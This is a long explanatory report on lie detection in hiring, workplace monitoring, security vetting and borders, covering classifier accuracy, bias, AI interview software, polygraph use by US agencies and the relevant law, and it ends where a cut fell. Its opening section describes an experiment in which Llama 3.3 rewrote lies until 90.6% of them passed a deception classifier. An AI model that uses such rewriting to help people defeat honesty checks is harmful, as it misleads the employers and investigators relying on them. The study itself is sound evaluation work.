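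People and the language model Llama 3.3 tried to make lies pass as truths and truths pass as lies without changing their meaning. They had up to ten tries at each statement and saw the classifier's score after each one. The preregistered analysis covered 501 sets of attempts, 223 by people and 278 by the model.

| | Rewritten by people | Rewritten by Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as truths | 52.7% | 90.6% |
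| Truths that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Classifier's AUROC afterwards | 0.59 | 0.77 |

People's rewrites lowered the AUROC more than Llama's did, but Llama was much better at making lies pass as truth. It made nearly every statement sound more truthful, even when it was supposed to do the opposite. The rewritten truths still tended to score as more truthful than the rewritten lies, so the AUROC stayed fairly high, but almost all the lies now fell on the honest side of the threshold.

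A real applicant would probably not see the classifier's score, but Llama got 53.8% of lies past the classifier on its first try, without any feedback. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase the statements, without mentioning lies, 35.4% of the lies still passed. Pfründer and colleagues warn that translating or summarising a statement might have the same effect. If so, an interviewer who edited her notes before running them through the software could accidentally clear a liar.

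These figures may not apply to other detectors. The researchers tested only one classifier, using only statements it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. Scores that extreme are partly luck, so they would tend to move towards the middle after any rewriting. This may explain some of the effect of plain paraphrasing, but not why Llama did much better when told to make the lies sound true.

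The 75% detector flagged 38 liars and 238 honest people. If all 38 liars had first asked a language model to rewrite their answers, and it had succeeded as often as Llama did, only about four of them would be flagged. The 238 honest people would still be flagged if they had written their own answers. Fewer than 2% of flagged applicants would then be liars, compared with 5% of all applicants, so a flag would be weak evidence of honesty.

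Honest applicants could use a chatbot too, and many might do so just to improve their writing. Pfründer and colleagues didn't test whether this would help people the classifier had wrongly flagged, because their test left out statements it had misclassified. If it does help, the people most likely to be accused would be those who write without help, honest or not. The detector would miss liars who prepared, and they may well be the ones an employer most wants to find.

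### Do some groups face more false accusations?

A detector with an overall false positive rate of 25% might flag 20% of honest people in one group and 40% in another. If both groups lie equally often, honest people in the second group are twice as likely to be falsely accused, and a flag against someone in that group is weaker evidence of lying. If 5% of people in each group lie and the detector catches three-quarters of them, 16% of the flagged people in the first group would have lied, but only 9% in the second.

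There is good reason to expect such differences by language, since true accounts in a second language can resemble lies. Software that detects AI-written text can similarly mistake an unfamiliar style for misconduct. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes research on 16 such systems, which were more likely to label essays by learners of English as machine-written.

There is less direct evidence about lie detectors. In Velutharambath and colleagues' study, language models told to reason step by step often had much higher false positive rates on German texts than on English ones. The researchers call the differences relatively minor and suggest that they may arise because the models learned mainly from English. Loconte and colleagues found that 82% of the 289 reports in their meta-analysis used English data, so there has been little chance to learn how well detectors work in other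 languages. They also cite evidence that some cues to lying carry over between topics within a language but not between languages.

The evidence on disability comes from human judges. For *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2021) interviewed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults about an envelope of money. None of them had taken it, and all of them said so. Then 713 other people each watched one interview and rated how deceptive the person seemed on a scale from 2 to 12. They rated the autistic adults 0.86 points higher on average.

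The researchers had expected behaviour such as looking away or fidgeting to explain the gap, but none of the behaviours they measured did. When viewers learned that the person might be autistic, the gap shrank to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant. An autistic applicant might therefore have to disclose a diagnosis to be believed. But the problem may depend on the setting. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which autistic witnesses described an event without being suspected of anything, and mock jurors found them as credible as other witnesses.

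Software wouldn't necessarily share this bias, but a classifier trained on human impressions of who is lying could learn to reproduce it.

There is mostly too little data to tell whether lie detectors falsely accuse people of some races, or one sex, more often than others. The National Research Council said the polygraph might treat ethnic groups differently, but that this remained uncertain. Philosophybear had only about 80 honest statements from each group. A study would need roughly 300 per group, each from a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 20% and 30%. The meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues doesn't compare accuracy by the speaker's sex, race or disability in its main results. To find out whether a detector is fair to its own applicants, an employer would usually have to test it on them and know which of them had told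 the truth.

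## What happens when employers use such tools in hiring and monitoring?

Employers buy tests for lying, interview software that scores applicants on several traits (sometimes including honesty or trustworthiness), and software that reads employees' messages and scores them for risk or mood. These products can look alike, but their scores measure different things, so an accuracy figure for one kind is weak evidence of how accurate the others are.

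### What the products measure

Converus sells EyeDetect, an eye-tracking test, as a lie detector. Whoever orders the test receives a probability that the person tested was deceptive. The evidence for the test's accuracy comes mainly from its developers.

With interview software, applicants usually answer set questions alone in front of a webcam, and a program scores the recording. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined one commercial platform's "affinity" score. The software tracks facial movements, such as raised eyebrows, and a neural network turns them into a score out of 100. The vendor defines affinity as a measure of politeness, trustworthiness, compassion and cooperation.

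The vendor also claims correlations above 0.95, but doesn't say in its description what the score correlates with. If the vendor means people's own answers to personality questionnaires, the claim is hard to believe, because none of the methods that Zhu and colleagues tried on 518 interviews reached a correlation above 0.26.

Monitoring software analyses messages that staff have already sent by email or chat. It might label a message as hostile or track the mood of a team, and a manager or compliance officer sees the result. The software can do this without assessing whether the writer believes what they wrote. An angry message may be sincere, and someone may falsely claim in a friendly, calm tone that a project is on schedule. To validate a risk score, an independent researcher would need to know which employees did something wrong, including those the software missed.

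### Why employers want to check

Applicants can now get help from AI during an interview as well as before it. In the latest Institute of Student Employers survey of British employers that recruit graduates and apprentices (ISE, 2026), 92% had suspected or confirmed misconduct by candidates, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. The most common forms were unauthorised use of AI in interviews and in online assessments. According to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), 66% reported at least one case in an interview, and 47% reported AI use in online assessments.

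These percentages count employers, not applicants. Graduate jobs attracted 141 applications each, and an employer that suspected one candidate all year counts toward the 92% just as much as one that catches somebody every week. In ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), only 15% of employers said they encountered cheating frequently, up from 7% a year earlier.

Unclear rules may explain some of the misconduct. In the 2025 survey, 46% of employers accepted candidates' use of AI at some stages, but 45% had given no guidance on when it was appropriate. By 2026, 82% gave guidance. HRreview's *Fears of AI cheating in hiring ‘overblown’* quotes someone who says the fear is out of proportion and compares using AI to asking a friend for help.

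Unlike an applicant who lies about their past, one who secretly reads out a chatbot's answer deceives the interviewer about who wrote it, even if every sentence is true. A lie detector that looks for signs that people disbelieve what they are saying would miss this.

Recruiters therefore look for other signs. Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, told reporters that he notices delays, filler phrases such as "That's a good question" and unnaturally formal language. His agency tends to end the interview when these signs appear. As Tech Times UK points out, honest candidates also pause and speak formally. Someone who learned English mainly from textbooks might show all three signs.

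Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates because they mistook them for AI. That figure counts recruiters who made the mistake at least once, so it doesn't give a false positive rate.

### How applicants behave when an AI is judging

Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and his colleagues tested whether automated judging changes what applicants say. They recruited 466 people to apply for an invented management job. Each person recorded two answers, one about a complex task they had explained to others and one about what they would do after a mistake that nobody noticed. Applicants had 90 seconds to prepare each answer and up to 90 seconds to speak, and could earn a $4 bonus for performing well.

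The researchers told 161 of the applicants that a person would judge their recording and 153 that an AI would. They told the other 152 that an AI would judge it and explained how the AI worked. According to *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026), the researchers told this last group that the AI would look at facial expressions, sentiment and keywords, and rate their teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality.

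Afterwards, applicants rated their agreement with statements such as "I told fictional stories to best present my credentials" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 2.1 for those who expected an unexplained AI and 1.5 for those who had the explanation, no different from the average for those who expected a human judge. Applicants facing the unexplained AI were also more stressed and made less effort to promote their real strengths.

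On average, applicants in every group admitted to making up little, and the unexplained AI raised the average by about half a point. Small bonuses might not tempt people to lie as much as a career would, but the results were similar when the researchers tested another 291 people with a $12 bonus.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with real paid work. They paid people $3 to write 200 words on green technology, then let them apply for a two-hour job that paid $50, with 100 places available. The 398 who applied recorded interviews, and 398 people who worked full-time each judged one interview. Each rater read the applicant's 200 words, then watched the interview and scored how much the applicant seemed to be inventing.

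| Judge the applicant expected | Invention admitted by applicants | Invention perceived by raters | Interview performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | −0.15 | 2.92 | 0.17 |
| A person, with an explanation | −0.10 | 2.91 | 0.07 |
| An AI | 0.30 | 3.55 | −0.23 |
| An AI, with an explanation | −0.06 | 3.05 | 0.01 |

The second and fourth columns show how far each group was from the overall average, in standard deviations. Explaining the criteria reduced both admitted and perceived invention when the judge was an AI. It made no difference when the judge was a person, perhaps because applicants already know roughly what a human interviewer wants. The improvement in interview performance was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

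### Who noticed the inventions?

Melancon writes that human evaluators seemed able to discern the embellishment and generally penalised it. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Applicants who expected an unexplained AI were more stressed, and nervous applicants may get low marks even when they are honest. A difference between group averages also doesn't show that raters could identify which applicants had lied. The raters had also read a sample of the applicant's work, which an interviewer may not have done.

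The raters also scored each interview with Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist for judging testimony. Applicants who admitted to inventing more had lower scores, as the theory predicts. But the correlation was only −0.13, so the scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in what applicants admitted.

The commercial software didn't penalise invention. In the first experiment, applicants who expected an unexplained AI admitted to the most invention, yet their affinity score, which is supposed to include trustworthiness, averaged 61.4, compared with 56.8 for each of the other two groups. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it may not hold up. But a score derived from facial movements can't show whether a story is true, and someone performing hard for the camera may well look friendlier.

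If the result holds up, candour puts applicants at a disadvantage, because the explanation that led them to invent less also lowered their average affinity score by 4.6 points.

Having a recruiter watch the video as well may not solve the problem, because people apparently can't reliably tell when to trust a score. In another experiment, 932 raters judged the original 466 interviews, half of them with AI scores to help. Lakhiwal and colleagues found that raters who saw the scores relied on them and discounted their own judgement, although the scores did not separate honest from deceptive behaviour. Kleinberg and Verschuere's reviewers, by contrast, too often overruled a classifier that was better than they were.

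### Does an AI judge always encourage lying?

Other experiments have produced mixed results. An early one, Langer, König and Hemsing's *Is anybody listening?* (2020), suggested that automatic evaluation might reduce deceptive self-presentation. In *The Impact of AI Interviews on Candidates' Deceptive Impression Management*, Yang, Zhang and Xie gave 200 people interview scenarios and found the opposite. Participants felt less guilty about deceiving an AI than a person, and the effect was stronger among anxious people.

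The design of the software may explain part of the disagreement. Suen and Hung (2024), in *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces on job candidates*, tested three interfaces on real applicants and found that some increased deceptive self-presentation while others reduced it. Suen also worked on the Georgia study, which varied the explanation rather than the interface.

Applicants may also change how they present themselves without inventing anything. HR Dive describes research from the University of St. Gallen and Erasmus University Rotterdam that began with a survey of 1,421 job candidates. People who thought an AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical side because they believed an AI would value it. An employer looking for a sympathetic nurse could get a less accurate picture of every applicant, including the honest ones. Employers therefore can't assume that an AI interviewer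 will deter lying or leave applicants' answers unchanged.

### What applicants and employees stand to lose

Applicants usually have to agree to an automated interview, but Lakhiwal says that if your dream company wants to interview you with AI, "you really don't have a lot of choice". With 141 applications for each graduate job, an employer can easily do without an applicant who refuses. An employee who objects to message monitoring may have to find another job. Consent under these conditions doesn't show that people consider the test accurate or fair.

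Applicants who fail often don't find out why. Lakhiwal and colleagues collected comments from students who had taken automated interviews. One, who had been rejected again, complained, "There is no way to know what sort of impression I was creating." If an employer phones Priya about the applicant who says she resigned when Priya had fired her, the applicant can dispute what Priya says or produce a letter. She can say little against an affinity score of 57.

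Explaining the criteria would help, and in the Georgia study it also reduced stress. But it can make applicants more candid and comfortable without making the score more accurate. Lakhiwal and colleagues review work by Ostinelli and others in which merely knowing that an explanation existed gave people a false sense of understanding and led them to trust an algorithm too much. Applicants' opinions are a poor guide, since some studies find that they consider algorithmic hiring less fair than human decisions and at least one finds that they consider it fairer.

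Monitoring can make people hide things that have nothing to do with dishonesty. Lakhiwal and colleagues cite research published by Bernstein in 2012, in which factory workers under constant observation concealed what they were doing, and both learning and productivity suffered. Some privacy improved productivity and innovation. This is only indirect evidence about message scoring, because watching someone work with their hands differs from reading their email. Still, an employee who knows that negative messages count against her has a reason to report a troubled project by phone or not at all, which would leave her employer with calmer messages but less information.

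Employers could also use old messages as training data. philosophybear's method did best when it also had labelled statements by the same speaker. An employer has years of each employee's messages and could label some of them using its own records. If an employee told her manager that a report was finished, but the file shows she hadn't started it, the employer could label her message as false and possibly a lie. It could do this without her ever agreeing to take part in a lie-detection test.

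This use is hypothetical, and an employee's excuses about deadlines might be useless as a baseline for judging anything else she says. But she may find it harder to defend herself against a system that her employer says was trained on her own lies, even if the system is wrong about her.

### The case for using software anyway

Employers judge applicants' honesty with or without software, and unaided people are only slightly more accurate than chance. Software at least applies the same procedure to everyone, and an employer can measure its errors more easily than those of fifty interviewers.

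AI hiring tools can also save employers time and money. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* credits the consumer goods company Unilever with saving 50,000 hours and more than $1 million by using the vendor HireVue's tools to assess early-career applicants. In ISE's 2025 survey, 94% of employers said AI made recruitment faster and more efficient. These benefits are real, but a fast tool can still misjudge whether a candidate is honest.

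The best use of a lie detector in hiring is probably to decide which claims to check first. If the employer with 1,000 applicants had time for only 100 phone calls, it would expose about 14 liars by calling about people the 75% detector flagged, compared with five if it chose people at random. The honest people it called about would lose little, as long as the employer based its hiring decisions only on what it learned from the calls.

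This argument works only if the detector is accurate on the employer's own questions. If inventive applicants get higher trustworthiness scores, as in the Georgia study, checking the people with the lowest scores could be worse than checking at random. The recruiter who rates the interview shouldn't see the flag, since it could influence the rating.

An employer or vendor could randomly assign applicants to test whether such a system improves hiring. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job either to the usual CV screening or to a structured video interview with an AI, followed by human evaluation. Two of the researchers work for micro1, which sells such interviews. To test an honesty score this way, researchers would also have to verify the applicants' claims.

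### Checking the claims instead

Employers can often check an applicant's claims directly. A university can confirm a degree, and a former employer can confirm dates and duties. These checks don't depend on how nervous, fluent or expressive the applicant is.

Reference checks have weaknesses. FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing* describes a 2026 report from Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, in which 86% of recruiters had caught or suspected fraud by candidates in the past year. Recruiters mentioned fake references most often (51%), ahead of exaggerated CVs (35%). A reference check is therefore much more reliable if the employer looks up the former company's number instead of calling the one on the CV. Even a genuine referee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the applicant should have a chance to reply.

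Work samples avoid much of the problem, because an applicant who can do the job in front of the employer has less reason to lie about her experience. Unsupervised samples are easy to complete with AI, as employers have found with online assessments. An employer could set the task in person, or ask the applicant to explain and change her work afterwards. According to ISE's 2025 survey, employers still run almost all in-person interviews, group tasks and role plays without automation.

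Checking also burdens applicants. The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn't need to be the CIA* (2026) calls new security features and identity checks in recruitment a depressing consequence of an AI arms race. An employer can reduce the intrusion by verifying only the claims that matter for the job, and only for the people it is about to hire.

Employers lose little by telling applicants what an interview will assess. A 2008 study by Klehe and others, which Lakhiwal and colleagues also cite, found that applicants did better in structured interviews when they knew the criteria, and that the interviews predicted job performance at least as well.

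## Who would gain power if lie detection improved?

An employer who wrongly suspects someone of lying can fire or refuse to hire them. A government that makes the same mistake can also withdraw their security clearance, refuse them entry at a border or open a criminal investigation. American agencies already use polygraphs to decide who to trust with secrets, and the Pentagon has been looking for a better method.

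### The Pentagon's plans

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets people who need access to American military secrets. In 2024, DCSA asked universities about building a system that would record a person's bodily responses during an interview, analyse the person's language and use both to steer the questioning. It expected experts on large language models to help explore the idea. The Defense Innovation Unit, another Pentagon office, sought related technology for a programme called Polygraph+. According to DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes*, the unit wanted sensors that don't touch the person and software that could score a test in place of a human examiner.

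Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reported from declassified slides and earlier official statements that by July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When she asked for a response to critics of these plans, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency replied at the end of September that its "Modernizing Polygraph" research did not include generative AI, large language models, or the analysis of facial expressions or voices. It added that it would keep monitoring new technologies in case they became useful.

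This denial does not cover everything in the slides, which also described models that search spoken and written language for patterns of "deceptive speech". Sternstein notes that DCSA did not address these. A classifier that counts words is neither generative nor a large language model, so DCSA could be developing one without contradicting its statement. The statement does rule out philosophybear's method, which needs a language model. Vendors already offer governments software of the kind DCSA did not address. Carahsoft's *AI-Powered Deception Detection at Scale* advertises a product for continuously vetting staff with clearances, but an advertisement is no evidence that an agency has bought the product or that it works.

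DCSA's list of exclusions doesn't mention eye tracking either. After the "mixed" trial of EyeDetect, DCSA's polygraph centre commissioned a government laboratory to write its own scoring algorithm, and Congress added $3 million for the research in fiscal 2023. Biometric Update also describes plans for a field trial with questions relevant to the Texas–Mexico border. The fiscal 2026 budget documents included a promise to collect more data but listed no new money. Biometric Update found nothing in the main federal directives on clearances that authorised agencies to use eye movements as evidence.

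### Polygraphs against leakers

In spring 2025, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security used polygraphs to look for employees who had leaked information to journalists, according to NPR's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, personally asked for tests of certain employees, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. Some questions were about loyalty rather than leaks. Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, writes that examiners reportedly asked a senior FBI employee about negative remarks on the bureau's director, Kash Patel.

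The Pentagon gave polygraph tests to people around Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for several weeks that spring. Lamothe and Nakashima report in *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House* that the White House had the tests stopped after Patrick Weaver, one of Hegseth's advisers, learned he might be tested and complained to White House officials.

The pause didn't last. By October 2025, the Pentagon had drafted a plan for random polygraphs in a workforce of more than 5,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In August 2026, investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, to find the source of reports about a munitions shortage in the Iran war, according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026). The FBI had reportedly tested more than two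 dozen people that spring, after an unflattering article about Patel. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FBI Director Kash Patel targets press* (2026), Patel told the Senate that he doesn't order polygraphs, but people familiar with the tests told reporters he had ordered them.

There is little public evidence that the tests identified a leaker. *Acting FEMA Administrator Cameron Hamilton Polygraphed in DHS Leak Investigation* found no sign that the homeland security department's polygraphs had done so, although agencies could have kept any successes secret. In 1982, the Pentagon used polygraphs to look for a leaker on a board of 30 officials. It didn't find the leaker, and it falsely accused John Tillson, a director of manpower management. He cleared his name only because a reporter assured the defence secretary that Tillson was not the source.

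An inaccurate test can still be useful to the people who give it. Thomas Mauriello, who has given about 1,200 polygraph tests, told NPR that the test works best for getting people to confess, and that some confess before he attaches the sensors. A commentary in Defense One (2025) describes good applicants who volunteered old drug use or minor security lapses after an examiner hinted at a problem with their charts. The threat of a test may also stop an employee from talking to a journalist, even if the test would not have detected it.

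In Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026), national security lawyer Dan Meyer says American agencies use the polygraph because they have no other tool. He expects AI to produce something better eventually.

### A lie detector for travellers

The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, whose developers wanted travellers to answer questions in front of a webcam at home before their trip. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, worked out from public documents how the software judged travellers. It turned short segments of video into 38 numbers for features such as blinking and reddening skin. A neural network scored each segment, and the answer's score was the average across its segments.

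To train and test the network, the developers had 32 people play honest or deceptive travellers. The deceptive ones received false identities and packed a suitcase with soap powder, which stood in for drugs. The developers reported an accuracy of about 75% on people the network hadn't been trained on. They extracted 86,586 training examples from the recordings, but little can be learned about how other people behave from thousands of examples of one face. Only ten of the participants were women, and ten had an Asian or Arab background. The participants also had far less to fear than a smuggler, or an honest traveller who might miss a family funeral.

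The project planned pilots at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, which could have shown how the software performed on real travellers. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission about the results. He writes in *iBorderCtrl* that the home affairs commissioner had to admit that the project never evaluated the software's error rate, how many people it labelled as liars or whether it made more mistakes about some groups.

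Breyer also sued for the project's documents. The courts gave him access to general discussions of the technology's reliability and ethics, but let the EU withhold details of iBorderCtrl's own system to protect commercial interests. The EU's highest court upheld this in September 2023, according to *EU iBorderCtrl*. A traveller wrongly flagged by the software would have had little chance of challenging the result if even a legislator couldn't see the evidence about false alarms.

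Biometric Update reports that the programme appears to have ended in 2019, and *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) found no lie detectors in use at EU borders. Governments sometimes give up on these tools. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried voice analysis for three years and spent £2.4 million before deciding it wasn't useful.

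### Would better detection entrench the powerful?

Philosophybear argues that people's feelings affect what they write, even when they try to hide them, and that language models can detect those feelings. Because powerful organisations can collect people's words and induce them to produce more, Philosophybear worries that better detection would mostly benefit those who already have power, and could help a government stay in office indefinitely.

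Philosophybear's experiment gives some evidence that feelings show in text, but the people writing were describing acquaintances and had no reason to fear the reader. An official who has to praise a minister can repeat standard phrases, keep the praise short or have a chatbot write it. If everyone's praise follows the same template, it will contain little trace of what anyone feels.

A classifier also needs training examples that are known to be sincere or insincere. The participants in the experiment told the researchers whom they really liked, but few officials would admit that their praise of the minister was false. A government could train on volunteers, but they would have little at stake. It could also use old messages from officials it later caught plotting, but they may have been worse at hiding their feelings than those it didn't catch. The lack of good examples is a serious obstacle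 to building an accurate loyalty test, though a vendor could still sell an inaccurate one.

Powerful organisations have an advantage, mainly because they have authority over people. A government can require an employee to answer a question, check her answer against private records and punish her for the result. A citizen can do none of this to a minister. DCSA has enrolled millions of people in continuous vetting, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, but this began with checks of criminal records, not of what people write. Computing is a smaller advantage, since Philosophybear used a small model that anyone can download. Citizens also have hours of politicians' speeches to analyse, although these may reveal more about the speechwriter's feelings than the politician's.

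Officials can put their careers at risk by testing a superior, even when arranging such tests is their job. In July 2025, the acting head of America's civilian cybersecurity agency, Madhu Gottumukkala, failed a polygraph he needed to pass to access a sensitive intelligence programme. The homeland security department then put the staff who had arranged the test on leave and suspended the security clearances of at least six people. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026) reports that the department cleared them the following March, a month after Gottumukkala had moved to another post. Failing a polygraph doesn't prove that he lied, but this case and Weaver's complaint support philosophybear's doubt that ordinary people could use lie detection against the powerful.

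Whether lie detection would keep a government in power depends partly on how accurate the detector is. Suppose five people in a ministry of 5,000 are plotting against the minister. A detector that correctly classifies 75% of plotters and 75% of loyal staff would flag about four plotters and 1,250 loyal people. A minister who dismissed them all would cripple the ministry and make many new enemies, although the fear of being flagged might discourage plots. A very accurate detector would make the minister's position much more stable, because the minister could remove the plotters and leave everyone else alone. Greater accuracy would protect loyal employees from false accusations, but it would endanger whistle-blowers and dissidents, who have good reasons to conceal what they think.

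### Officials, treaties and innocent suspects

Reliable lie detection could also strengthen institutions worth keeping. Sam Harris, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, welcomed the prospect in *The Moral Landscape* (2010), imagining that people would come to expect complete honesty on certain occasions, such as press conferences and job interviews. Lie detection at press conferences would give the public more power by showing whether a minister was lying, but at job interviews it would give employers more power over applicants, who usually couldn't insist that an employer take the same test before promising them a promotion.

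Citizens could reduce this inequality by requiring that the powerful be tested first, for example by making candidates for high office answer questions about bribes. But the officials subject to such a rule would probably have to enact it, and whoever chose the questions, the software and the threshold would gain much influence over elections.

Treaties are a more promising case, because each country can refuse to sign unless the other accepts the same tests. Two governments that fear each other's secret weapons programmes might both disarm if their leaders could prove that they intended to comply. A lie detector would still miss some violations. A government could send a negotiator who knew nothing about a secret programme, or a sincere leader could later change her mind or lose office. Each side would also have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the detector or trained its leaders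 to beat it. Lie detection might therefore supplement inspections, but could hardly replace them.

Innocent suspects might benefit most, since they often have no other way to prove their innocence. A US statute already lets the defence department use polygraphs to help people clear themselves of allegations in security investigations (GovInfo).

However, a voluntary test can put pressure on people who don't want to take it. Suppose ten of 100 suspects are guilty and a perfect lie detector becomes available. Eighty innocent suspects take the test and pass. The ten guilty suspects refuse, as do ten innocent ones who object on principle or have an unrelated secret. The chance that someone who refuses is guilty is now 50%, up from 10% before anyone was tested. The legal scholar Scott Peppet described this process in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). As more people disclose favourable information about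 themselves, others look bad for withholding theirs, until they effectively have to disclose it too.

### Does mental privacy cover published words?

One response is to give people a right to keep their thoughts private. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, defends a right to "cognitive liberty", meaning self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. This right includes mental privacy and freedom of thought. She treats freedom of thought as absolute but thinks other important interests can sometimes outweigh mental privacy.

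Her book is mainly about devices that record brain activity. In *Beyond neural data* (2024), Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Farahany argue that protecting only brain recordings is too narrow, because data from other sensors, such as eye trackers, can also reveal mental states. Their argument would cover EyeDetect. A blog post is a harder case, because its author chose to write it and no sensor was involved.

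In *Brain Data in Context* (2023), Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera question whether brain data needs a special right. They argue that for now it raises much the same privacy concerns as online surveillance and other familiar ways of collecting data. They prefer to ask whether information flows in a way that fits the setting in which people shared it. On this view, an employer could read an employee's message about a late delivery to deal with the delivery, but could wrong her by analysing the same message to find out whether she secretly dislikes her manager.

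A good argument against a broad ban on such inferences is that people have always inferred more from writing than it states, and a ban would also forbid much of what biographers and journalists do. The counterargument is that people who publish a sentence haven't chosen to publish everything a machine can extract from it. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that police generally need a warrant to examine a home with a thermal camera, even though the heat escapes into the street. Writers could anticipate what human readers might notice but not what a future classifier might find, and they can't take back what they published ten years ago.

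A rule about how organisations use these inferences would avoid most of this difficulty. It could let a blogger speculate about a politician's feelings but forbid police or employers to act on a classifier's guess about someone's feelings.

### Should researchers publish such methods?

Philosophybear hesitated before publishing, having found no earlier work that combined some of the experiment's steps, such as using a speaker's other statements together with machine learning. Philosophybear went ahead mainly because intelligence agencies, start-ups and academics were already working on the problem with far more data and computing power, and were unlikely to learn much from the post. The public, however, could learn that the danger was real. Philosophybear called the post a "fire alarm" and thought the rise from 75% to 94% would make people pay attention.

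The post also includes detailed instructions for repeating the experiment, including the layer and regression settings. Philosophybear wanted sceptics to be able to check the result, and estimated that a reader could take the general description and reconstruct nearly everything in an afternoon.

A warning of this kind also helps anyone who wants to build the technology, because they learn from it that the approach can work and that they should keep the topic fixed and collect labelled statements from the same speaker. Philosophybear acknowledges the risk, and hopes not to join a "long tradition" of safety researchers who advanced what they were warning about. But the argument that experts already know all this applies best to intelligence agencies. A small police force, a suspicious employer or a controlling partner has no research team, and would gain more from instructions that take an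 afternoon to follow.

Philosophybear could have published the results and sent the instructions only to researchers who asked. That would have slowed down some careless users, though not by much if the general description is enough to reproduce the method. It would also have made the claim harder to check, because the published details let readers see that the classifier seems to detect liking rather than lying and that the 94% result may be inflated. A vendor could still quote the 94% without the caveats, and a buyer who hadn't read the post might believe it.

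## Which laws limit lie detection at work?

Legal limits on lie detection at work depend on where the employer is, what the tool measures and, in some places, what the employer wants to find out. US federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs and similar devices. Massachusetts bans a much wider range of tests, and the European Union bans most AI that infers emotions from workers' faces, voices or bodies. These rules mostly cover tools that measure the body, so they often don't apply to software that analyses only words.

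### The federal ban in the United States

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test. They also may not use or ask about the results of such a test, or punish anyone for refusing to take one.

The Labor Department's regulations, in *Title 29* of the eCFR, also forbid employers to bluff with a polygraph. An employer may not connect an employee to a polygraph it doesn't intend to use, leave one in the interview room or hint that it might use one. An employer that reports a theft may let the police test a suspect on its premises during working hours, but may not pay for the test or receive information from it.

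The Act exempts federal, state and local government employers, so it didn't prevent the FBI and the Pentagon from testing their staff for leaks. The federal government may also test some contractors' employees. Private employers have only narrow exemptions, mainly for security firms, drug companies and investigations of a specific theft or similar loss. Even then, the only lie detector they may use is a polygraph, which the regulations define as an instrument that records at least breathing, the skin's electrical response and changes in the heart and circulation. A shop therefore probably couldn't use EyeDetect, which only tracks the eyes, on an employee suspected of stealing from the till, even if it could lawfully give her a polygraph test.

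### Does the federal ban cover software that reads text?

The statute's definition, in GovInfo's *§ 2001. Definitions*, covers the polygraph, the voice stress analyser and two related machines. It also covers "any other similar device", mechanical or electrical, whose results are used to give a diagnostic opinion on a person's honesty.

The law might cover an employer who runs a classifier on the transcript of an applicant's interview, since a computer is an electrical device and "probably lying" is an opinion about honesty. But the machines the law lists measure the body or the voice, so a court could easily decide that a program that analyzes only words isn't similar to them. The regulations also exclude written or oral "honesty" tests, even when a machine scores them. That exclusion was presumably meant for questionnaires about attitudes to theft, but an applicant's answers to set questions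 arguably fit it too.

Emails fit the exclusion badly because nobody writes them as a test, but this also makes the ban harder to apply. An employee whose employer secretly scores her old messages has not taken a test in the ordinary sense. She could argue that the employer used the results of a lie detector test, which the Act separately forbids, but she would have to persuade a court that scoring her messages was a test and that the classifier was a "similar device" under the Act.

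Text-only software is therefore probably outside the federal ban, but a court could read the Act more broadly than the Labor Department does. The statute lists what the term lie detector "includes", which could leave room for unlisted tools, while the department's regulations list what it "means". Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

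The regulations are clearer about voice stress analysis, and count any system that uses it as a lie detector, even if the system gives no opinion on honesty. Interview software that measured strain in an applicant's voice would be illegal even if it reported only her "confidence", but a program that judged her honesty from a transcript of the same answers would probably be legal. This distinction has little to do with accuracy, since software that analyses wording is more accurate on average than the voice stress programs tested in Oklahoma.

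### Massachusetts

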